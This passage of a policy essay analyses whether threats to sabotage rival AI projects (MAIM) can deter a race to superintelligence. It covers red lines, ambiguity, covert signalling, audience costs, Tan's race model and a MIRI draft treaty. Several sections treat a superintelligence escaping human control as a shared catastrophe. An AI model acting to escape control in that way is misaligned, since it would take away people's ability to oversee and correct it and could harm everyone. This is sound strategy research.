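| 2 | 6% | 23 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 9% | 23 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 12% | 23 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 15% | 23 | 23.3 |

In the first month, for example, waiting brings a 3 percent chance of losing 40, a 10 percent chance of losing nothing and an 87 percent chance of having to attack next month anyway. The expected loss is 21.2, so the government waits. It waits again in each of the next three months, and each decision is right given what it knows. It would attack in the fifth month, but by then there is a 22 percent chance that the project has already escaped, in which case the last delay allowed the escape.

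The rival can work this out before it starts. It has about a 31 percent chance of success, either because it gets out of reach in time or because the attack fails. It has a 37 percent chance of losing its project, and otherwise the two sides settle. Racing is therefore worth about 1.3 to the rival, whereas it would be worth −2 if the government were certain to attack in the first month. Because the government is free to wait, a rival that it could have deterred races instead. A fixed line would have been useful even though the government was willing to attack all along.

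This government could at least see the danger growing. If it kept believing that the monthly risk was 3 percent, it would never attack, and the rival would get away slightly more than half the time. A frightened government could make the opposite mistake and attack immediately because it put the first month's risk at 20 percent when the real risk was only 3 percent. Arnold worries that each side might attack early because it expects the other to do so.

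The example depends on the government having something to wait for. With no chance of a settlement, it would attack in the first month. But governments usually do have something to wait for, such as better intelligence, a new round of talks or the possibility that the rival's project will fail on its own. A fixed line would make them give up those opportunities. If the line were in the wrong place, it would also commit them to attacking a harmless project.

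### Does ambiguity deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines set in advance. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. The United States also maintains "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan, leaving open whether it would fight if China attacked the island.

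It is hard to tell from these cases whether ambiguity works, because the feared attack may have been unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of a major attack on the power grid would be 5 percent each year without the threat, and 1 percent if the threat worked. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 60 percent if the threat didn't work and about 90 percent if it did. Someone who initially thought the threat had a 50 percent chance of working should therefore be only about 60 percent sure that it worked after ten years without an attack. Even if the threat did work, that wouldn't show whether a precise threat would have worked better.

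The cases also differ in what is ambiguous. Over Taiwan, the American response is uncertain but the trigger is fairly clear. Abecassis calls the start of a large-scale attack the implicit red line, and an invasion fleet would be hard to mistake for anything else. Delaney's example involves a border, the kind of line Schelling recommended, and the doubt is about how much trespassing a country will tolerate. A state racing to superintelligence might not cross any line that is as easy to recognise.

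The cyber example is closer to AI because the damage from a cyberattack is a matter of degree, but it is less encouraging than it looks. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. The hint of nuclear retaliation may have prevented the worst attacks, but it has left plenty of room for smaller ones. Leaving that room could be riskier with AI, because small advances could add up to superintelligence, while small attacks on a power grid don't necessarily add up to a blackout.

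Unclear lines have also failed to deter. Schelling suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that the attackers hoped was too small to provoke an American response. He thought the Soviet Union had used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience was limited. The United States responded in both cases, so neither was an empty threat. But its rivals discovered the line by crossing it, and the results were a war and a nuclear crisis.

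Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to the law, which often relies on vague words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law unusually fragile because it avoids such words. This is a good argument against very precise lines, since a taxpayer who knows exactly where the limit is can go right up to it. But a vague law works because a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, and the judge loses nothing by ruling against someone. In a dispute over AI, the threatening government would have to judge, and ruling against its rival might start a war.

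They and Delaney add that governments can clarify a vague line through talks and, if those fail, through the early stages of escalation. This would help most if the government had already decided where the line was. A government can decide on a line and keep it secret, and the difference between a secret line and an undecided one matters a lot when a rival advances in small steps.

Suppose a rival can take ten steps towards superintelligence. It gains 1 from each step that triggers no response and loses 5 from a step that does, so a step is worth taking if the chance of a response is below one in six. The rival knows there is a line but thinks it is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps. The first step therefore has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a response. If nothing happens, the line must be at one of the other nine, so the second step has a one-in-nine chance. By the fifth step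 the chance has reached one in six, and the rival has nothing to gain by taking it. Keeping the line secret works better here than announcing a line at the eighth step, which would let the rival take seven steps safely.

Now suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the government has a line. The first step has a one-in-twenty chance of triggering a response. Each time nothing happens, the rival becomes more confident that no line exists, which offsets much of the increase in risk. At the tenth step the chance is still only one in eleven, so the rival takes all ten steps. To make it stop before the tenth, the government would have had to convince it from the start that the chance of a line was at least two in three. A government that plans to judge each step when it comes will find that hard, because the rival can guess how those judgements will usually turn out.

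## Does the AI escalation ladder leave something to chance?

A rival that doubts whether a government has a red line may still worry that events will get out of hand. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance relies on this worry, so it needs neither a fixed line nor a promise to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to deter because it would stop the project, and they didn't design MAIM as a threat of Schelling's kind. But every rung of their ladder carries some risk of a wider war that neither side wants, and a government has little enough to lose by using the lower rungs that a rival can believe it would.

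Even a small risk of war could make the threat of sabotage deter a rival. In an earlier example, the government lost 15 by sabotaging the rival's project and averted an expected loss of 24, but racing was still worth 1 to the rival, so the rival raced. The government could have deterred it by adding a punishment, but only by committing itself to carry the punishment out. Now suppose sabotage also brings a 1 percent risk of a war in which each side would lose 300. This lowers the value of racing by 3, so the rival stops. It also raises the government's expected loss from sabotage to 18, which is still less than 24. Any risk between about a third of a percent and 3 percent would deter the rival and still leave the government better off carrying out the sabotage than allowing the race. Because this risk comes with the sabotage, it can replace the punishment without anyone having to decide to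 inflict one.

This works only if the victim can't fully control the risk either. After an attack on its data centre, the victim decides whether to retaliate. If its leaders were sure they would stay calm, they could prevent a war by doing nothing, and only the saboteur would have to worry about one. For this to work, they have to fear that public anger, a nervous commander or a lapse in their own judgement might push them into retaliating.

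Mueller, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that wars don't start by accident, and he calls the historical evidence for this strong. He also warns that a small war can turn into a big one, which is consistent with his assumption if leaders choose each step. Pauly and McDermott's version of brinkmanship allows for such choices, because it puts the uncertainty in leaders' own decisions.

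### Where would the uncontrolled risk come from?

Schelling's theory requires the rival to see the risk and to be able to reduce it by giving way. The main ways sabotage could lead to a wider war differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

A government whose training run fails might blame foreign sabotage for a mistake its own engineers made, or blame the wrong country. Fearon points out that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy has penetrated it. There could also be many suspects, and Mueller mentions proxies and even AI companies attacking their commercial rivals.

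A saboteur can't easily use the risk of misattribution as a threat. It could warn that someone might blame the wrong country, but identifying its own attacks to prove the point would clear up the confusion. The target couldn't remove the risk by giving in, either, since equipment would still fail and other countries would still have hackers. Fearon thinks this kind of doubt could even make peace slightly more likely, because a government that can't trust its own systems has more reason to avoid starting a complicated military operation.

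Damage to the civilian economy is much easier for both sides to foresee. Mueller's list of possible targets includes power stations and transmission lines, which also serve homes and hospitals. A government that could quietly accept the loss of a training run might be unable to ignore a blackout in a large city.

The saboteur can also see the risk of escalation, and may decide not to attack. The risk would help deter racing only if the rival expected the saboteur to attack anyway. Keeping data centres away from cities, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would protect civilians but also remove one of the most visible sources of shared risk.

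Misread intelligence could lead a government to attack a harmless project. The rival can guess that this might happen, but it can't see the other government's intelligence. A government that advertised its poor intelligence would also weaken its claim to know when someone had crossed a red line. Complying may not protect the rival much, either. If a racing project had a 60 percent chance of being attacked and a compliant one 40 percent, the rival's incentive to comply would come only from the 20-percentage-point difference.

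Armed forces on alert come closest to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A rival can see bombers dispersing and ships leaving port, and the government can stand them down if the rival gives way. The danger is also real. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) refers to many occasions when American or Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack. Fearon adds that AI-driven advances in missile defence or targeting might lead states to deploy and control their nuclear weapons in more dangerous ways.

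But a secret cyberattack on a training run doesn't put anyone's forces on alert unless the victim discovers it and reacts. A government that wanted to use this risk would have to create a visible crisis, as Kennedy did with the blockade of Cuba, whereas the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder are largely ways to avoid one.

### Does clarity weaken the threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain their escalation ladders, discuss red lines and accept inspections. They write that deterrence "does not need to be a guessing game". These measures should make a limited attack less likely to lead to war, but that also makes the attack less frightening. If better communication cut the risk of war in the earlier example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, racing would be worth 0.7 to the rival, so the rival would race.

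This matters most for the severe threats at the top of the ladder. A government may be unwilling to launch missiles at a nuclear power's data centres, and its rival may know this. But if a low-level cyberattack could set off a chain of events that ended in a missile attack, the rival would have to take that outcome seriously. If both governments can reliably stop at each rung, the rival can tolerate the lower ones and trust that the government won't choose to go higher. Cold War strategists called a similar problem the stability-instability paradox. When both sides are confident that a conflict won't become nuclear, starting a smaller one may seem less risky.

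The kind of ambiguity Hendrycks and Khoja recommend wouldn't restore this danger. It leaves the rival unsure what the government will decide, but the rival already doubts that the government is willing to attack.

The case for clarity is that it prevents accidental wars, and it doesn't always weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends on how much racing raises the risk of war. Suppose that when communication is poor, the risk of war is 5 percent if the rival races and 4 percent if it complies, so racing adds one percentage point. Clear ladders and inspections might reduce these risks to 2 percent and 0.5 percent. War would be much less likely in both cases, but racing would now add 1.5 points, so the rival would have more reason to stop.

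The effect therefore depends on which mistakes a measure prevents. Inspections that show a project is harmless mostly reduce the danger to states that comply. A hotline that helps leaders calm down after any incident also makes racing safer for states that don't comply. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably accept some loss of deterrence for a lower risk of nuclear war, which seems reasonable, but they would then have to rely more on sabotage working.

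### Can covert sabotage send a message?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if other communication fails, early escalation will show the rival that it has crossed a line and that the attacker is willing to go further. But the early rungs are mostly covert, so the attacker would be sending a message through an act it was trying to hide.

In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo challenge the usual view that secret action reveals little about a government's intentions. They studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War, and argue that states share a "basic communicative grammar" for covert activity.

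O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, explains the three reasons the reviewed article gives for why covert action can show resolve. The intervening state spends resources it can't recover. It also risks provoking the other side into escalating. And leaders who face opposition at home can show foreign governments that they are more willing to take risks than their domestic rivals.

O'Rourke finds their case persuasive but points out that acting openly usually increases all these costs and risks. A rival could therefore take secrecy as a sign of weakness. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and six overt ones. In Guatemala in 1954 and Chile between 1964 and 1973, American officials knew an invasion was more likely to succeed, but they didn't think the stakes justified one. A rival that saw these covert operations as a step towards invasion would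 have been mistaken.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the meaning of covert action depends on the alternatives. If a government can't realistically act in the open, its rival will compare the covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing, and will be more impressed. This probably applies to the United States and China, since an open attack by either could lead to nuclear war. But MAIM's escalation ladder requires the rival to believe that an open attack might come next, and the covert attack is impressive because an open one seems out of the question. O'Rourke asks how a state could use covert action to show that it would also act openly, since covert action in the case studies seems mainly to have shown a willingness to act covertly.

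The rival also has to notice the sabotage. Suppose a large training run has a 20 percent chance of failing on its own and a 60 percent chance of failing if someone sabotages it. A rival that initially sees a 10 percent chance that it is the target of a sabotage campaign should raise this to 25 percent after one failure, 50 percent after two in a row and 75 percent after three. By then the saboteur has risked revealing its methods three times.

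*Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, describes a similar trade-off for secret military capabilities in general. Revealing one can bring political advantages but can also make it less effective in war.

American officials have sometimes talked publicly about cyber operations they wanted others to notice. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) gives operations against Iran and Russia as examples. Officials also told the Washington Post that they were developing information warfare tactics to use against senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Defense One describes such announcements as a way of tying one's hands. They make the message clearer by giving up some secrecy.

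Private knowledge between governments may be enough to convey a message. According to a review of Carson's book *Secret Wars* on the national security site Lawfare, great powers often knew about each other's covert interventions and helped keep them secret. Carson's cases include air battles between American and Soviet pilots in the Korean War. According to another review, for the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, secrecy hid the fighting from hawkish publics who might have demanded escalation. Sabotage could work the same way, as a warning that only the two governments understand. This would make it less dangerous, but it would also remove one of the pressures that could push the situation out of control.

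### What if the shared disaster is the AI itself?

Like war, a superintelligence that escaped human control could be a disaster for all the rivals. The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that this shared danger may not restrain governments at all, even though the danger of nuclear war has.

Tan models two states that are racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying the system, and π the chance that it stays under control. If it doesn't, both states lose D. In the simplest case, where the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

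First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in a state's payoff whether it goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state therefore prefers to go first when πV > I, regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose winning is worth 20, deployment costs 8, and there is an 80 percent chance that the system stays under control. These are the results for catastrophes of different sizes:

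| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 |

In the last two rows, both states would be better off if nobody deployed anything. Each still prefers to deploy first, because it expects the other to do so otherwise. Tan calls this the "suicide region". With these numbers, a state will race if the prize is worth more than 10. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when the prize is worth more than 35 if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, or more than 260 if the loss is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

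This differs from Schelling's brink, where either player can end the danger for both by giving way, so a worse disaster makes both more willing to do so. In Tan's race, a state that gives way lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system. A shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes mutually assured destruction in this race as "merely a baseline condition".

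The argument also leads Tan to doubt that a limited AI disaster would make governments slow down. It might convince them that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that would only increase D, which cancels out.

### When does the catastrophe cancel out?

The most important assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy if the other state waits. Suppose instead that it will do so with probability r. Waiting then brings an expected loss of r(1 − π)D, so the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a worse one makes restraint more attractive. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, a state in the example should deploy first only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to deploy. With a loss of 1,000, it would have to be more than 96 percent sure.

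For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* rejects as implausible the assumption that a rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments can influence whether it does. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, using another model, found that states could sustain cooperation if the harm from losing control exceeded the advantage of going first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their model covers the period before a race begins and his covers a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but it means his result follows partly from assuming that it is too late to stop.

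Tan also assumes that both states are equally good at keeping an AI under control. If a state instead believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's has only 70 percent, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium is worth 10 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. If they thought the rival was more careful, the same calculation would give them a reason to hold back.

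The losses must also be equal, because if the state that deployed an unsafe system lost more, the extra loss wouldn't cancel out. Tan acknowledges that countries may differ in how exposed they are to a catastrophe but leaves this for later work.

The cancellation depends less on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the catastrophe would still cancel out, but the states would race only if the prize were worth more than 20 instead of 10. If they shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to hurry.

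Finally, the calculation compares going first with coming second at a single moment. It leaves out what both states would gain by waiting longer, even though Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes a system safer. That gain could be large when the systems are still very unsafe, but neither state can get it unless the other also waits.

Tan's model doesn't include sabotage, and adding it changes the result. Suppose a state could wait and sabotage its rival's project with a 60 percent chance of success. If a catastrophe would cost 100, waiting would bring an expected loss of 8, leaving aside the cost of sabotage, compared with 12 for deploying first, so the state would wait. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, waiting would be slightly better even if sabotage had only a 5 percent chance of success. This may be the best argument for MAIM as a way to slow a race, because sabotage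 gives a state that fears losing control of AI an alternative to building it first. The argument holds only if the state fears its own system enough to hold back and sabotage doesn't itself cause a disaster.

Transparency has a less certain effect. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while neither state is close to deployment, because each can see that it has time to work on safety. Near the end of the race, a state that learned its rival was about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the sabotage threat will lead to inspections, but a state could also learn from those inspections that it is about to lose, and panic.

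### A "hair-trigger balance of AI terror"

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM could create this panic long before anyone finished a superintelligence. In a passage Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they argue that each side would find it so hard to tell when a rival's project had become dangerous that it would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first.

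Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to many other objections, that the race creates this danger with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* supports part of this reply, since it also lists preventive war among the dangers of racing.

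A shared doctrine could still make an existing danger worse. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and every percentage point of risk it sees from the other side adds half a point to its own chance of attacking. Each then has a 4 percent chance of attacking. If every point adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the chance rises to 20 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their reply where the original 2 percent comes from. Their critics also worry about how strongly each side reacts to the other.

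MAIM's advocates have a good answer to part of this worry. The householder might shoot first because a dead burglar can't shoot back, but a state that loses its data centres can still retaliate with its missiles and many of its hackers. Attacking first therefore does little to protect the attacker's own AI project, unless the victim's ability to respond depends on the AI it has just lost. States feel pressure to act quickly mainly because they fear that a rival will finish its project, and they would have that fear even without MAIM.

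Misperception is harder to dismiss. A government that has prepared sabotage plans and told its analysts to look for signs of a bid for dominance is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that isn't looking. Clear communication and inspections could reduce this danger, but governments may start making the threats well before they agree on these safeguards.

A government that doesn't fear a rival's superintelligence also has little reason to threaten an attack on it. Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that most reports described Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best models. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate AI's future military power if its rival already feels insecure. This advice is difficult for supporters of MAIM to follow,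 because their strategy relies on governments fearing a rival's superintelligence.

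## Can governments bind themselves to respond?

A government that wants a rival to expect a response can promise one in public, pass a law requiring one, write it into military doctrine or sign a treaty. Any of these can make backing down harder. But someone always keeps the power to cancel the response, or to decide that it isn't time to respond yet.

This matters most for threats a government would rather not carry out, such as an open attack on a nuclear power's data centres or retaliation for sabotage.

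### Who can undo a promise?

The United States could get out of each kind of commitment in a different way:

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How fast | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The president who made it, or a successor | At once, at some political cost | The words, but not how the president will interpret them later |
| Law | Congress and the president, or often the president alone through a waiver | Months for a repeal, a day for a waiver | The full text |
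| Declared doctrine | The president | At once, though usually after a change of president | The published version, but not the secret plans |
| Alliance or treaty | Any member that leaves | Often a year's notice | The text, but not private understandings |

A law seems the hardest of these to undo, because repealing it takes a vote, but it may not make a reluctant president fight. Congress can more easily stop a president from fighting, by refusing the money. When Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, it "authorized and directed" President Roosevelt to use the armed forces, but he had asked for the declaration. More often, Congress authorizes force and lets the president decide whether to use it.

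Even a law that calls for a specific act may let the government avoid doing it. In 1995 Congress passed a law to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents postponed it for about two decades, until Donald Trump moved the embassy in 2018.

The commitment to Taiwan that Schelling described as a public ceremony lasted about 25 years. Congress repealed the Formosa resolution in 1974, and the defence treaty ended in 1980, a year after President Carter gave notice. A 1979 law made it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but left the president and Congress to decide what to do if one came.

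Alliance commitments also let governments decide how to respond. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary". In 2014 the allies agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and that they would decide case by case. It is therefore uncertain whether sabotage of a British data centre would bring in the whole alliance.

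A law could still make it harder for a president to ignore a rival's progress. In 2015 Congress required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with that year's nuclear deal. Trump certified it twice and then refused, months before he left the deal. A similar law on AI could make the president report every quarter whether any foreign project had fully automated its research. The president could then no longer avoid a decision by never stating a view. But the law would not force the president to attack if a project had reached that point, and a public report would show the rival how much American intelligence knew.

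### What do leaders pay for backing down?

A public pledge binds a leader mainly through audience costs, the penalties at home for backing down. These are hard to measure because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid threats they might not carry out, so the heaviest penalties rarely appear in the historical record.

In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) got around this with survey experiments. In one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the others read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions, so only the president's behaviour differed. Disapproval was 33 percent when the president stayed out and 49 percent when the president made an empty threat.

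Audience costs can influence leaders only if leaders expect them. In 2006, Tomz and three students presented nearly the same story to 47 British members of Parliament. Of those who heard about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who heard that the prime minister had stayed out. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be from 19 to 66 points, but even a 19-point gap suggests that politicians worry about audience costs.

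The 16-point penalty compares an empty threat with staying out, but a president whose threat has failed can no longer stay out and must either back down or fight. If fighting would lose the president 25 points of approval, a 16-point penalty for backing down isn't enough to make fighting the better choice politically. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) therefore compared backing down with all of a president's other options, and found that audience costs can be so large that a president would sometimes do better politically to fight a war the country won't win. Costs that large would make a threat very believable, but relying on them in a dispute between nuclear powers is alarming.

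The threat also has to convince foreign leaders. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment with members of Israel's parliament on how they judge another country's signals. Both the politicians and the public saw a country as more resolved when it tied its hands or sunk costs. But the politicians differed a lot in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy. Their military and political experience made little difference. The same American pledge might therefore impress one Chinese leader but not another.

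### Do audience costs show up in real crises?

Historical research is much less encouraging. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. One reason is that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to bind themselves. In an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the threatener didn't already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". When they issued a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight.

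Vague threats make it easier to find excuses later. A leader can argue that the rival's action wasn't the kind the threat covered, that a concession on something else has removed the need to act, or that a mild response such as boycotting the Olympics fulfilled the threat.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader keeps a promise. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. A hawkish public may well punish a leader who backs down, but it might have punished inaction even without a threat. In that case the threat adds little to what the leader stands to lose.

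The historian Marc Trachtenberg likewise found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of the dozen great-power crises he examined. Slantchev (2012), in *Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that in several of these crises both sides had ruled out force, so the theory wouldn't predict an effect. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, shared the doubts about audience costs but thought case histories were a poor way to test for them.

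The experiments and the histories may both be right. If voters dislike empty threats and leaders know it, leaders will keep their threats vague, and historians will find few cases of voters punishing a leader for an empty one. Under MAIM, a government could therefore probably bind itself to some extent by making a clear enough public threat, but most governments would avoid making one.

### The red line in Syria

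In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama described his red line as "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that crossing it would "change my calculus". He didn't say how many weapons he meant or what he would do. The following June, the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more support.

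On 21 August 2013, a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Obama decided to bomb Syrian military targets. Then the British Parliament voted against joining in, and on 31 August he announced that he would ask Congress first, although he said he could legally act without it. Many members of Congress were reluctant, and more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them. When Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and neither chamber held one. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals over the following year.

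Obama's red line probably brought him closer to attacking than he would otherwise have come, and his secretary of state argued publicly that American credibility was at stake. But the voters who were supposed to punish him for backing down mostly didn't want him to attack. Critics in Washington blamed him for years. He later said he was proud of his decision not to attack, and that proving a willingness to drop bombs was a terrible reason to drop them.

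The threat didn't deter the attack on Ghouta, but the prospect of American strikes probably helped bring about the disarmament deal. The deal was incomplete, and Syrian forces used nerve gas again in April 2017. Within three days, President Trump, who had publicly urged Obama not to attack in 2013, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. A rival that predicted American behaviour from each president's earlier statements would have been wrong both times.

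A president who had promised to stop a rival's superintelligence project could avoid acting, as the United States did in Syria, by treating early violations as too small to count, waiting for allies, asking Congress, and accepting a partial concession. In Syria, about three weeks passed between the chemical attack and the deal. A rival close to superintelligence might use that much time to put itself beyond the reach of American missiles, which Syria couldn't do.

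### Washington and Beijing

An American president can order covert sabotage with little help from Congress. The president must make a written "finding" that the operation supports a specific foreign policy aim and is important to national security, and must report it to the intelligence committees or, in especially sensitive cases, to as few as eight congressional leaders. Neither group can veto the operation. A 2018 law also made it easier for the military to carry out secret cyber operations without a finding.

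For open attacks, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the US president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. A missile strike on a few data centres could be over on the first day, before either deadline.

These powers make it easier to believe that a president could carry out a threat of sabotage, but they don't commit the president to doing so. Congress is told about covert operations the president approves but may never learn of one the president considered and dropped, so a president could back down from covert sabotage without being punished even by the few people cleared to know about it.

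In China, Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces. No opposition party or independent court can hold him to a promise. Chinese law can sound more binding than American law. Under the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, the state "shall" use "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted", but the same leaders decide when those chances have run out.

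It is harder to say how much a Chinese leader would suffer at home for backing down. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, important influences on audience costs include a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries. China's censorship and lack of competitive elections should therefore protect its leaders from punishment by ordinary citizens, but other powerful people in the party may still punish them.

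Tomz asked British politicians whether the leader of a democracy or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down. The leader of a democracy was chosen by 46 percent and the dictator by 32 percent, while 22 percent saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. A dictator who loses power may also be killed, while a prime minister can retire. These impressions are not evidence about China, but they are a reason not to assume that Xi could back down without consequences.

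The Chinese government can also raise or lower the public pressure on itself by allowing or preventing protests. It allowed protests at American diplomatic buildings after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, it kept protesters off the streets. Protests make it harder for the government to compromise, and foreign governments can see them. But the government decides during the crisis whether to allow them, so it isn't bound beforehand.

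In 2022 China warned that its army would not "sit idly by" if Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When she went anyway, China held large military exercises around the island, and some nationalists complained online that this wasn't enough. Xi Jinping won a third term as party leader two months later. The warning had been vague enough that the exercises could count as carrying it out.

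Another problem for Washington is that Beijing might dismiss a president's pledge as a speech for voters, even if the president took a real political risk by making it. Snyder and Borghard conclude that authoritarian leaders facing a democracy's threats don't think about audience costs the way the theory assumes.

### Would a treaty make the response automatic?

A government that can't bind itself might do better as part of a group. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. The treaty would begin with the United States and China and then expand to as many countries as possible.

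The draft sets an unusually precise red line. It would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had used. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The response is much less definite. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, a member "may" take "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member should try measures such as sanctions first. An Executive Council could recommend Protective Actions but not order them. Each member would decide for itself whether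 to act, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

The procedures before an attack would be fast by diplomatic standards. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council called for an inspection, the member would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council could call for one only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and its willingness to attack.

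The draft would do more to change the consequences of an attack than to compel one. Members would agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. Fear of retaliation may be all that keeps a government from attacking, and this promise would remove that fear if the government believed it. But a state that had broken the treaty to build superintelligence might break this promise too. The clause would probably have more influence on that state's allies, who might otherwise feel obliged to help it.

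The draft also gives some assurance to states that comply. An attacker would have to publicly state its targets and what would make it stop, and would have to stop once the coalition confirmed that the work had ended. It couldn't use the attack to change a government or take territory.

Leaving the treaty would take 12 months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. On paper, these terms close a gap found in many treaties. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar efforts have failed. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement like the one they propose.

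Another proposal would extend MAIM by putting most of the world's advanced chips under an international organization and giving many sovereign states the power to intervene. A vote by perhaps 30 percent of the members would be enough to switch off a dangerous project. A state with the means could also attack alone as a last resort. Neither response would be automatic, and the plan favours ambiguous thresholds, partly so that governments don't feel forced to escalate to protect their credibility.

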